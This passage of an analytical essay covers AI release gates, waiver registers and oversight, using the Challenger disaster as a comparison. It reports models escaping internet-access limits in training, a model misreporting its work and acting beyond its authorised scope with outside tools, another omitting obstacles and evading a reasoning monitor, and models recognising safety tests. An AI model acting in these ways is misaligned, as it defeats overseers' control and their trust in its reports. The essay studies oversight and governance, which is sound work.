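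Robinson also doubts that the lessons last. In August OpenAI promised that staff would be alerted within 30 minutes of a problem and that unresolved issues would automatically pause the work, according to CyberScoop. Robinson's essay cites a later lapse, in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically block the model as it should have, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. The alert was an improvement on the break-in at Hugging Face, but when an automatic stop fails, whoever is on call still has to decide whether to halt the work.

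Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection so that one error doesn't cause a disaster. In an extract from the essay, published by thezvi, he says that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. Aviation also learns from its failures, but the FAA's rule required long test runs before an engine could be certified.

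### When release teaches something

The debate after Robinson's essay was partly about what "iterative deployment" means. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with flaws the developer already knows about, which speeds up shipping but not learning.

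roon answered that iterative deployment had been a "massive success", and that if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this from deploying them. This is true as far as it goes, but it makes the policy hard to fault, because a quiet release counts as a success and a harmful one counts as a lesson. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, in the same exchange quoted by thezvi, conceded more. He called the core of Robinson's critique correct and said that practices which had worked for the models of a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

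Brundage's distinction gives a test for a launch gate. Before the release, the team writes down what it doesn't know, what it expects to observe and what result would make it stop. If the team can't name anything it would learn, it can't justify the release as a way to learn. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have done fairly badly on this test, because some of OpenAI's testers already had doubts, and a few more days of testing might have confirmed them without exposing hundreds of millions of people to the model.

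Learning from release also works badly when outsiders are harmed, and limiting access does little to limit the harm if the model can get out. Employees who try an unfinished model have some idea of what they are using, but Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Transformer reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aircraft falling during a test flight on people who weren't even passengers.

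Trial and error also works only if the developer can still correct a mistake afterwards. Robinson cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board and has warned that rapid gains in capability could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. People disagree widely about how likely that is. But if it is possible at all, developers have to stop relying on trial and error before they reach that point, and they can't judge how close they are from a run of uneventful launches.

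## Keeping a record that shows drift

A company needs a way to tell how far its standard has moved, and it can't rely on a run of quiet launches for that. Staff memory is a poor guide too, because people change jobs and each step looked small at the time. Raw data helps only if someone puts it together. Marshall had the figures on O-ring damage, but nobody had combined them. Its director of reliability and quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, told the Rogers Commission that anyone who had done so would have seen the trend: "the data just jumps off the page at you".

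An *exception register* is a lasting list of waivers and accepted failures, with their reasons, owners, limits and expiry dates. It can reveal drift only if the company has also recorded its original standard.

### What a gate has to write down

The company should write down and date each blocking criterion before it tests the candidate. The record has to include the prompts, the grading instructions, the grader and the number of runs per prompt, because changing any of these can change the result.

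A date in the company's own files convinces only people who trust the company. Publishing the prompts would convince others, but the prompts might then end up in training data. Instead, the company can give an outsider a *cryptographic hash* of the prompt file before testing. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes, so the company can show the file later and prove that nobody has edited it.

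If someone changes how results are counted, the register should keep both the old and new scores. For the invented chat company's regraded answers, the entry would read "30 as first graded, 24 after regrading". For the dropped prompts, it would give 30 in 500 under the old definition and 18 in 440 under the new one. A reader who disagrees with the change can then still use the old figure.

The fixed baseline takes more work, because the company has to keep an old model usable and test it again each time. Retesting the old model also helps check the test. If the model failed on 20 prompts in January and fails on 28 of the same prompts in June, the model hasn't changed, so the difference comes from chance or from the grader. Automated graders are often AI models, and updating the grader can change every score at once.

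Releases that needed no exception also belong in the register, for the same reason that the invented rocket's undamaged flights mattered. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers compared only the damaged flights and missed a similar pattern. According to the Rogers Commission, 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or warmer had damage, as did all four at 63 degrees or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

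An exception also has to stay on the list when it stops being new. The commission found that NASA continued to track only anomalies outside its previous experience, so a major problem could drop out of the reporting system because it kept happening.

### One complete entry

This is how the register might record the invented company's waiver for a candidate that failed on 6% of its sycophancy prompts:

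| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and type | 7, one-off waiver |
| Criterion | No more than 25 failures on 500 sycophancy prompts; adopted 6 January, unchanged since |
| Result | 30 failures on 4 March; 31 on a fresh set of 500 on 6 March; all answers attached |
| Result under other definitions | 24 on the first set if six polite answers don't count; nobody has rechecked the 470 passes, so the 30 stands |
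| Fixed baseline | The model in service since January: 20 failures on each set |
| Reason for release | The model in service gives dangerous advice on drug doses and the candidate does not; none of the candidate's failures concerned health |
| Objections | One tester thinks long chats are worse than these prompts suggest; no data yet |
| Prediction | Two more fresh sets of 500, on days 10 and 20 after release, will each produce 35 failures or fewer, and nobody will find the model endorsing a plan to stop taking a medicine |
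| If the prediction proves false | The waiver ends that day, and no other update goes out until the fix is in or a new entry, which must quote this one, replaces it |
| Owner of the fix | J. Whitlock, engineer |
| Approval | Vice-president for product, 11 March |
| Release and expiry | 12 March; 11 April |
| Earlier waivers of this criterion | None |
| Closed | Blank until someone attaches a test result that meets the criterion |

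If the candidate's true failure rate is 6%, a set of 500 prompts will exceed the limit of 35 failures about 15% of the time, so two sets would end the waiver by chance about 28% of the time. If the true rate is 8%, at least one of the two sets will exceed the limit about 95% of the time. A false alarm only requires the company to make a new decision, which seems acceptable. If the company wants fewer false alarms, it should use larger sets, and it shouldn't be allowed to run a third set in the hope of cancelling a bad second one.

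Marshall's 1984 record of O-ring erosion already had several of these fields, including a prediction that erosion would not exceed 0.090 inch. But it included no instructions for what to do if erosion went past that limit. When a ring on flight 51-B eroded almost twice that much, the permission to fly remained in force even though the prediction it was based on had proved false.

The top-level review in July 1985 included an analysis of the failed ring. But the Rogers Commission found no mention there that the ring had lost far more material than the latest prediction for that kind of joint, which had by then been lowered to 0.070 inch. If the record had included a line cancelling the permission above a stated loss, reviewers would have had to compare the actual loss with the prediction.

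The record of the prediction also omitted its main assumption, that the ring had sealed. The chart for the March 1984 review, as the commission quotes it, gave 0.090 inch as the maximum possible erosion for both kinds of joint and did not mention that condition. If it had, someone could have asked how often a ring fails to seal and what would happen then.

Even if the permission had been voided, NASA could have issued a new one based on Mulloy's explanation for the 51-B ring, so the shuttle would not necessarily have been grounded. But NASA would have had to issue it openly, with a new prediction next to the failed one. In fact, when a commissioner suggested to Mulloy that NASA had relaxed its criteria as the damage grew, he agreed that this was true of the ring that never sealed.

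### Figures to follow over time

A reviewer can't reread every entry before every release. Five figures can show where to look:

| Figure | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Open exceptions | Fixes are not keeping up with releases | It falls when someone loosens the rule |
| Age of the oldest open exception | A temporary fault has become permanent | It restarts at zero if a renewal counts as a new waiver |
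| Renewals | Waivers are turning into rules | One long waiver can replace several short ones |
| Share of releases with at least one exception | The criterion no longer decides much | Combining or splitting updates changes the share |
| Revisions that loosen a rule, against those that tighten one | The standard is moving in one direction | A large change counts the same as a small one |

The figures have to be read together. Suppose the invented company has five open exceptions in September, the oldest of which is a 30-day waiver that is now 200 days old and on its sixth renewal. In October the company raises its limit from 5% to 7%. Three of the exceptions, including the oldest, close because their models now pass, and in December the report lists two open exceptions, both recent. Four of the five figures have improved and only the count of revisions has got worse, although nobody has fixed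 anything. The register should state whether each exception closed because of a fix, an expiry or a change of rule.

People will disagree about whether a revision loosened a rule, particularly if they wrote the revision. The company can settle many cases by rescoring its past releases under the new rule. The revision loosened the rule if a release that failed before would now pass, and tightened it if one that passed would now fail. Some revisions will do both. Others will change no past result, and for those the register should give made-up results that would pass under one version and fail under the other.

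Most of these counts will be small. If one of six releases needs an exception in the spring and three of six need one in the summer, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 27% of the time. The rise is a reason to read the three summer entries, but it is too little evidence to accuse anyone of lowering the standard.

A count of open problems is not much use without descriptions of them. According to the Rogers Commission, Marshall sent none of its monthly lists of open problems for 1984 and 1985 to the shuttle program's managers in Houston. One copy went to an engineer in flight control there. A safety contractor in Houston received a statistical summary of the problems' status without the descriptions, so it could count the open problems but not learn that one of them could destroy the shuttle.

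### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can't calculate all five figures for an AI developer without seeing its waivers. The best public material covers revisions, such as the change log in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy went from version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 to version 3.4 on 8 July, about one revision every five weeks. At that pace, few readers will compare each version with the previous one, and even fewer will compare the latest with the first.

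A log's usefulness also depends on how the company describes its own changes. In April 2026 Anthropic said readers had found two passages in version 3.0 unclear, including the definition of its AI research threshold. It reworded both and called the changes minor because, it said, neither significantly altered the policy's substance. That may be right, and answering readers' questions in public makes the log better. But a clarification can decide a borderline case. Outsiders could check Anthropic's description more easily if it gave an example that both wordings treat the same way and, if there is one, an example that they treat differently.

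In the same update, Anthropic reported meeting two goals from its safety roadmap, which were to launch several ambitious research projects and to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Readers of the update can't judge the internal report because they haven't read it.

Anthropic has also reported a breach of its own policy, a round of evaluations it finished three days late in 2024. A company that admits a harmless lapse is probably keeping some kind of record. A report that lists no lapses is harder to interpret, because there may have been none or nobody may have looked. GovAI values the transparency of the risk reports and roadmap that Anthropic introduced in 2026, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. When Anthropic finds no breaches, it could make its reports more informative by saying so and explaining how it looked.

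System cards contain more numbers than change logs do, but tests change from card to card. Between GPT-5.3 Instant's graphic violence score in OpenAI's March 2026 card and its successor's gore score in the May card, there is a fall of 7.8 points. But OpenAI retested GPT-5.3 Instant for the May card, and on the same test the fall was 16.4 points. Retesting the previous model allows a fair comparison from one model to the next, but for a fair comparison over several years, OpenAI would have to retest a much older model as well.

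### Forecasts locked before the data

OpenAI has tried something close to the prediction field. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which the company's researchers presented in June 2026. They take anonymized conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They count the bad replies to estimate how often the model will misbehave in use. After the release, they do the same count on real traffic and compare the result with the estimate.

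The researchers tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before they saw any usage data, so they couldn't adjust them to fit. They analysed the other three models after the outcomes were known, which is weaker evidence. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed significantly between versions, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while standard tests did so 54% of the time, close to chance.

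Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate, but a waiver decision depends on the rate. The earlier model wrote every reply except the last, so the simulation also can't show where the new model would have led the user over 20 replies, which matters for sycophancy. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't reliably detect very rare failures either. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of all 1.3 million would miss it about 88% of the time.

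Still, the study shows a weakness in fixed baselines. When asked, a model identified standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time, but it mistook real conversations for tests only 5.4% of the time, and it labelled simulated conversations as tests at a similarly low rate. If each generation of models gets better at recognising the company's old prompts and behaves well on them, scores could hold steady while behaviour in real use gets worse. A register should therefore have two baselines, one from the old prompts and one from replayed conversations.

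Outside researchers can also use the method. The forecasts were less accurate with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but still useful. An outsider could publish a forecast on the day of a release, and the company could later report what happened.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Since January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which Senate Bill 53 introduced, has required large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they left out and why, and keep the full text for five years. Violations can lead to civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

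The statute's 30-day period starts when a developer changes its framework, although the National Law Review paraphrases the rule as a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change. The statute therefore appears to allow a company to relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish the reason afterwards. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. With the same timing under this law, a company could publish its justification as late as 22 days after the release. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release, but the summary need not mention the rule change.

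The section sets no standard for the justification, so a weak one would seem to satisfy it. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This makes a specific claim, such as "we met both the March and the May standard", more credible, because a false one could violate the section. The same risk gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague wording.

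The law requires a public report for new models and "substantially modified" ones, but it also leaves each developer to decide when a modification is substantial and to describe in its framework how it decides. An update like the GPT‑4o one of April 2025 could be classified either way.

Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework and to notifying the EU's AI Office of it. They also set criteria for acceptable risk and send the office a report on each model before it goes on the market. They publish summaries of the framework and reports only "as necessary". The European public may therefore see less than California's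 public does, though the AI Office may see more.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might do this. It draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on California's law. The imaginary developer in the example reassesses its framework at least once a year, and whenever a material change could undermine the framework or the company's adherence to it. Including adherence is useful because a company that keeps missing a rule has to examine both the rule and its own conduct. The developer also keeps detailed records, and the framework has a section for a change log.

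It is too early to credit these duties with much effect. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day the version took effect, well within California's deadline, but it had also explained its revisions before the law existed. A developer that used to change its framework without giving reasons would be a better test. In Europe, the Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

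### Several inches of paper

The papers from NASA's readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight made a stack several inches thick, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in them. Mulloy had testified that everyone knew about the concern and that the review record would show it. A company could easily end up with a similar register, filling in every field without learning anything from it.

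The best protection is to make the register part of the gate. If the release software blocks releases while any waiver is past its expiry date, somebody has to deal with the entry even if nobody reads the register. Debian's tags work a little like this, since each one exempts a bug for a single release. The software should also keep each entry open until someone attaches a passing result. That would have prevented what happened in January 1986, when staff marked the erosion problem closed because they had received a letter asking for closure.

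Reviewers should also wait for the results of the previous release before approving the next one. NASA held its final readiness review for Challenger on 15 January 1986, three days after the previous shuttle flight took off. Inspectors found new O-ring erosion when that flight came back, but according to the Rogers Commission, nobody had entered it in the problem-tracking system by the time Challenger lifted off on 28 January.

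Entries need to appear where people do the work. For the orbiter, NASA's list of critical parts and the test requirements for each part had cross-references to each other. The booster's list had none. The instructions for technicians at the launch site didn't mark which tasks involved a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In a software company, a tester who opens the sycophancy criterion should see every waiver of it on the same screen.

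Keeping the register short is harder. With 829 waivers for the most critical parts, nobody could have given each one much attention, so a register needs to rank waivers by possible harm, and a reviewer should be able to read the top of the list in a few minutes. The company can also test whether anyone is paying attention by adding an expired dummy waiver and checking whether the next release stops.

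None of these measures helps if people read the record and accept the risk anyway. In August 1985 officials at NASA headquarters received a full history of the O-ring erosion, on paper and in person, and the shuttle kept flying. Publishing the register also makes a company that lists twelve waivers look worse than one that lists none, even if the second has called its failures something else. Outsiders can partly correct for this by checking system cards for regressions that have no matching entry in the register.

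The evidence for registers comes mainly from accidents, where investigators who already know what failed can easily find the missing entry. That is poor evidence that the entry would have changed the decision. A large company could get better evidence by giving a register to half of its product teams, chosen at random, a year before the rest. It could compare how many known failures each half fixed within 90 days and how many unrecorded exceptions an auditor found in each. Comparing the number of recorded exceptions would be misleading, because a team that starts keeping a register will record more of them even if nothing else has changed.

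## Deciding who may release over a failed criterion

Lawrence Mulloy imposed the launch constraint of July 1985 and, by his own account, waived it for seven flights in a row, the last of which was Challenger's. Nobody else had to agree to the waivers, so a good register would have listed all seven under his name but would not have stopped a launch.

### What might have worked in 1985

The simplest remedy is to require a signature from someone above the team that wants to launch. For the constraint, the signer would have been Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, or Jesse Moore at headquarters. Neither knew the constraint existed, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report it. A required signature is more reliable than a reporting rule because the team can't launch without it, whereas people can forget a report or decide that nobody needs it.

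Having a senior official decide would not have been enough. A headquarters official signed the 1983 waiver for the booster joint, and Moore left a review in July 1985 believing that a higher test pressure would deal with the erosion. Someone who hears only from people who want to launch will usually sign, so the signer needs separate advice, and NASA had little of it. According to the Rogers Commission, the chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety throughout the agency and had a staff of 20, one of whom spent 25 percent of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another 10 percent. At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

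Another remedy is to require a more senior person to sign each renewal. Suppose Mulloy could have waived the constraint alone the first time but needed Aldrich for the second flight, Moore for the third and NASA's administrator from the fourth. The administrator would have had to sign four times, including for Challenger's last flight. He would have been new to an explanation that Mulloy's colleagues had accepted for months, and he might have asked when the joint would be fixed. He might also have assumed that three people had already checked. To prevent that, each renewal request should state what has happened to the fix since the previous request.

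Automatic expiry would have changed little for Mulloy's waivers, because each already covered only one flight and he kept granting new ones. It would have mattered more for the 1983 waiver, which had no end date. A one-year limit would have required NASA to renew it by 28 March 1984. A shuttle had come back with an eroded ring in a field joint the month before, and on 30 March the top-level review accepted that the next flight might have some erosion too. With the renewal due that week, the reviewers would have had to consider both that the ring was burning and that it had no reliable backup.

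A cap on open exceptions makes people fix an old problem before they can fly with a new one. NASA could hardly have capped all 829 waivers for its most critical parts, since some parts can't have a backup, but it could have allowed no more than, say, two waived launch constraints at a time. But a cap also rewards people for marking problems closed before they are fixed. Thiokol asked to close the erosion problem in December 1985 while it was still looking for a new seal, and a cap would have given Marshall another reason to agree.

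A recorded right to dissent lets an engineer attach an objection to the waiver, and whoever signs has to answer it in writing. Roger Boisjoly sent his July 1985 warning about the field joint to his own vice president at Thiokol. If he could have attached it to the constraint, everyone who signed a waiver would have seen it. Somebody must also be responsible for passing dissent on. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch, and that the team managing the countdown included no safety staff.

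Marshall's 1980 letter put the burden of proof in the right place, and its wording was strict enough. It required engineers to resolve a problem or have good reason to expect that it would not recur on the next flight. But Mulloy, who needed the waiver, also decided what the letter meant, and he read it much more loosely.

I think requiring a signature from someone outside the booster project would have helped most, provided that the signer also interpreted the rule. But the constraint covered the nozzle joint, and Challenger was lost because a field joint failed. Enforcing the constraint could have saved the crew only by grounding the shuttle or by making someone ask why it left out the more dangerous joint.

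### Who decides at the AI companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate, but the company's leadership decides whether to release the model. When it is unclear whether the *Preparedness Framework* covers a model, the group makes the final decision. This gives it real power, because a model outside the framework doesn't have to pass this gate.

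Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until additional safeguards have reduced it enough, so its leadership can't openly accept an unacceptable risk. But if the same leaders also have the final say on what counts as too high, they don't need a waiver. They can conclude that the risk is acceptable, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether they had reinterpreted the criterion.

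OpenAI also has something like an expiry date. Every six months it decides whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. The last exception could apply quite often with releases as frequent as they were in the autumn of 2026.

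OpenAI's leadership gets safety advice from people who work in the part of the company that builds the models. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (aidatumpoint) says that a 2026 reorganisation put safety and research under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer. OpenAI has also broken up its Preparedness team, the third safety group it has dismantled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The reporting structure looks a lot like Marshall's, where quality assurance reported to the builders. A defender could answer that safety staff inside research hear about problems sooner. The merger also didn't prevent OpenAI from holding back GPT-6.1 Astra about two months later.

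OpenAI's framework has also fallen behind its models. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the highest capability level, though it didn't promise to. On 1 September 2026 it gave that rating to GPT-6 Astra, for hacking. In late October it released another Critical model, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version. That version calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which is easier than showing that the safeguards work. However, it separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

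Anthropic needs the approval of its board and the external trust if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway. Requiring higher-level approval here is sensible, because any company in a race can make that argument at any time.

Google has an alert that goes off before a model reaches one of the company's thresholds. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview set off the alert for cyberattacks, and Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards. An early alert gives a company time to prepare before anyone needs a waiver. But *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls it "chilling" that Google alone decides how to determine the threshold, whether a model has crossed it and what to do next. The complaint also applies, with some qualifications, to OpenAI and Anthropic.

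### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September, after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse at staying within its authorised scope, as it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

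The measures are known, and the baseline seems to have been the previous version, but the threshold and the scores are unknown. Jain's account doesn't name the person who made the decision, though OpenAI's framework assigns that decision to the leadership.

Giving up on GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have set OpenAI back only modestly. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, on 17 November. GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old at the time of the decision, stayed in service, and by late October the company was also selling two cheaper models from the 6.1 series, Terra and Sol. OpenAI could also still use the work on GPT-6.1 Astra, since it hoped to train the same base model further.

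This gate held, and OpenAI deserves credit for saying so in public, but it was a fairly easy case. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's complaint about how the model "communicates back to the user" about its work. A model that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The company had also stopped training its best models only days before because one of them had got online, so a risky launch would have looked terrible. OpenAI did release the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, which was a harder test because users liked the model.

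It is also unclear whether OpenAI held the next release to the same criterion. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by thezvi, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That sounds close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have applied a looser standard seven weeks later. Nobody outside the company can tell without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning, which makes it harder to catch a model that misreports.

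Suppose a sound gate stops nine out of ten models that should be stopped, and a weak gate stops three out of ten. Someone who starts out thinking a company's gate is equally likely to be either should be 75% confident that it is sound after seeing it stop one such model. If the next bad model gets through, that confidence should fall to 30%. The second update is harder to make because OpenAI announces the models it stops, while a bad model that gets through looks like any other release until something goes wrong.

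### Pausing training

OpenAI has applied gates to training as well as to release. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the company's August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

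On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in the network's settings and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded with another stop, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Bloomberg wrote on 17 November that training had "only recently resumed", which is hard to reconcile with an 11-day halt unless OpenAI restarted in stages.

OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is an improvement on July, when OpenAI took days to notice what its agents had done. But someone still has to give the order, and the added speed doesn't help if the team thinks the alert is harmless.

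Both pauses followed trouble, but a *safety case* is meant to come before it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of an activity is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation, ideally good enough to count as a safety case. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to train. If they have no evidence about some danger, the run stops, whereas in an ordinary review it would usually continue.

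The proposal includes several remedies that NASA lacked. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run, and staff would record dissents in a "pre-mortem", in which people consider beforehand how a plan could fail. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the approvals don't all come from one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That seems right to me, because the attempt is evidence about the model.

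Additional signatures help only if the signers know different things. Suppose each of three people would refuse half of the runs that ought to be refused. If they judge independently, at least one of them will refuse 87.5% of those runs. If all three rely on the same briefing from the team that wants to continue, the share refused could be close to 50%. Adding independent vetoes also blocks more sound runs. If each person would wrongly refuse one sound run in ten, the three together will block 27% of them.

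In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation. By November it listed them among the processes it had introduced. The documents now in use may therefore be much less rigorous than the term "safety case" implies. The November post is also vague about who has to see them. It says decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

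### What outsiders can enforce

An outside examiner can help even without a veto, because the people who sign then get advice from someone who doesn't work for the launch team. These are the main outside checks on OpenAI as of late 2026:

| Check | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Embedded assessors | Agreements of 16 November 2026 | Contracts with OpenAI; assessors can examine and publish |
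| Standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned by early 2027 | None yet |
| Lawsuits by Florida and California | Autumn 2026 | Binding if a court orders something |

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the accord asks each of its six signatories to monitor its models during training and deployment, put an internal team in charge of those controls, hire an outside party to assess them, and have both the team and the assessor report to an independent committee of the board. The reporting line is the best part, because Aldrich and Moore might have heard about the launch constraint if they had received reports from someone outside Mulloy's project. The rest of the accord adds little to what the leading companies had already promised, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

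OpenAI's embedded assessors come from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

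Apollo's publication terms are decent. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that these terms give Apollo less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September.

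Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, is more critical. In an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Her point about Slack is strong, because in the summer of 2026 the warning signs were spread across OpenAI's teams, and an outsider who could read all the teams' messages might have connected them.

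Anthropic has given employee-like access to the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products. NPR reports that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. METR, a nonprofit, has disclosed that it gets free computing from AI companies and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. NPR also found no law that yet requires outside evaluation, and evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a legal mandate because the companies "have all the bargaining power", he told NPR.

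The planned standards body could set shared criteria that no single company can loosen. Newman and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that such industry initiatives aren't necessarily independent, because the leading developers pay for nearly all of them. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society groups to help set the thresholds as well as check them, as they do for food and medicines.

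Only the lawsuits in the table could force OpenAI to stop. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its guardrails, and California has sued over what its attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Both suits are unresolved. Courts act slowly and after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for someone who can refuse a release before it happens.

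### The case against strict gates

A strict gate can keep a worse product in use, and a rule that counts only the risks of release leaves out the harm from the delay. Suppose the invented company's old model gives dangerous advice on drug doses 20 times a day, and the new one never does but fails the sycophancy limit. If the company delays the release for four weeks to bring the sycophancy down, users get 560 more dangerous answers from the old model.

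The best reply is to count the harm of waiting in the decision without shifting the burden of proof. The vice-president can argue that the new model is safer overall, but she has to show this to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. She should also have to explain why the company can't ship the dosing fix alone. If she is right, a good waiver process might delay the release by a day or two, during which users would get 20 to 40 more of those answers. Even that delay does harm, and a company that needs a week to find the right person to sign has a badly designed process.

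People also respond to strict gates by writing softer criteria. If only the board can waive a limit of 5%, a product team has a reason to propose 8% at the start. The obvious defence is to make changing a criterion at least as hard as waiving it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, several officers can propose changes, the legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to two boards or board committees "for oversight". OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons within 30 days, which helps, but oversight is a weaker requirement than approval. Outsiders would have less reason to soften the thresholds if they set them, but they would also know less about the models and could keep a bad measure in place for years.

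David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's launch reports until he resigned, doubts that rules are the main problem and blames the companies' culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The 1985 constraint partly supports his view, because Marshall had a strict rule but the manager who applied it read it loosely. Still, a company can decide this week to require a second signature, and nobody knows how to change a culture that fast.

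The hardest problem is competition, because a company that stops a release may lose customers to a rival that tests less. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. These are good conditions, because a developer has to produce evidence before relaxing its rules. Two companies with the same clause also couldn't use it to undercut each other in turn, because the one with weaker safeguards would not meet the last condition. But a company could still lower its safeguards most of the way to a careless rival's level, as long as it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

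OpenAI says that its training pause hurt it competitively and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. It might help if the companies talked to each other, but four of them have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down. According to the Center for AI Safety, the accord's most important effect may be to let companies meet about safety without breaking antitrust law.

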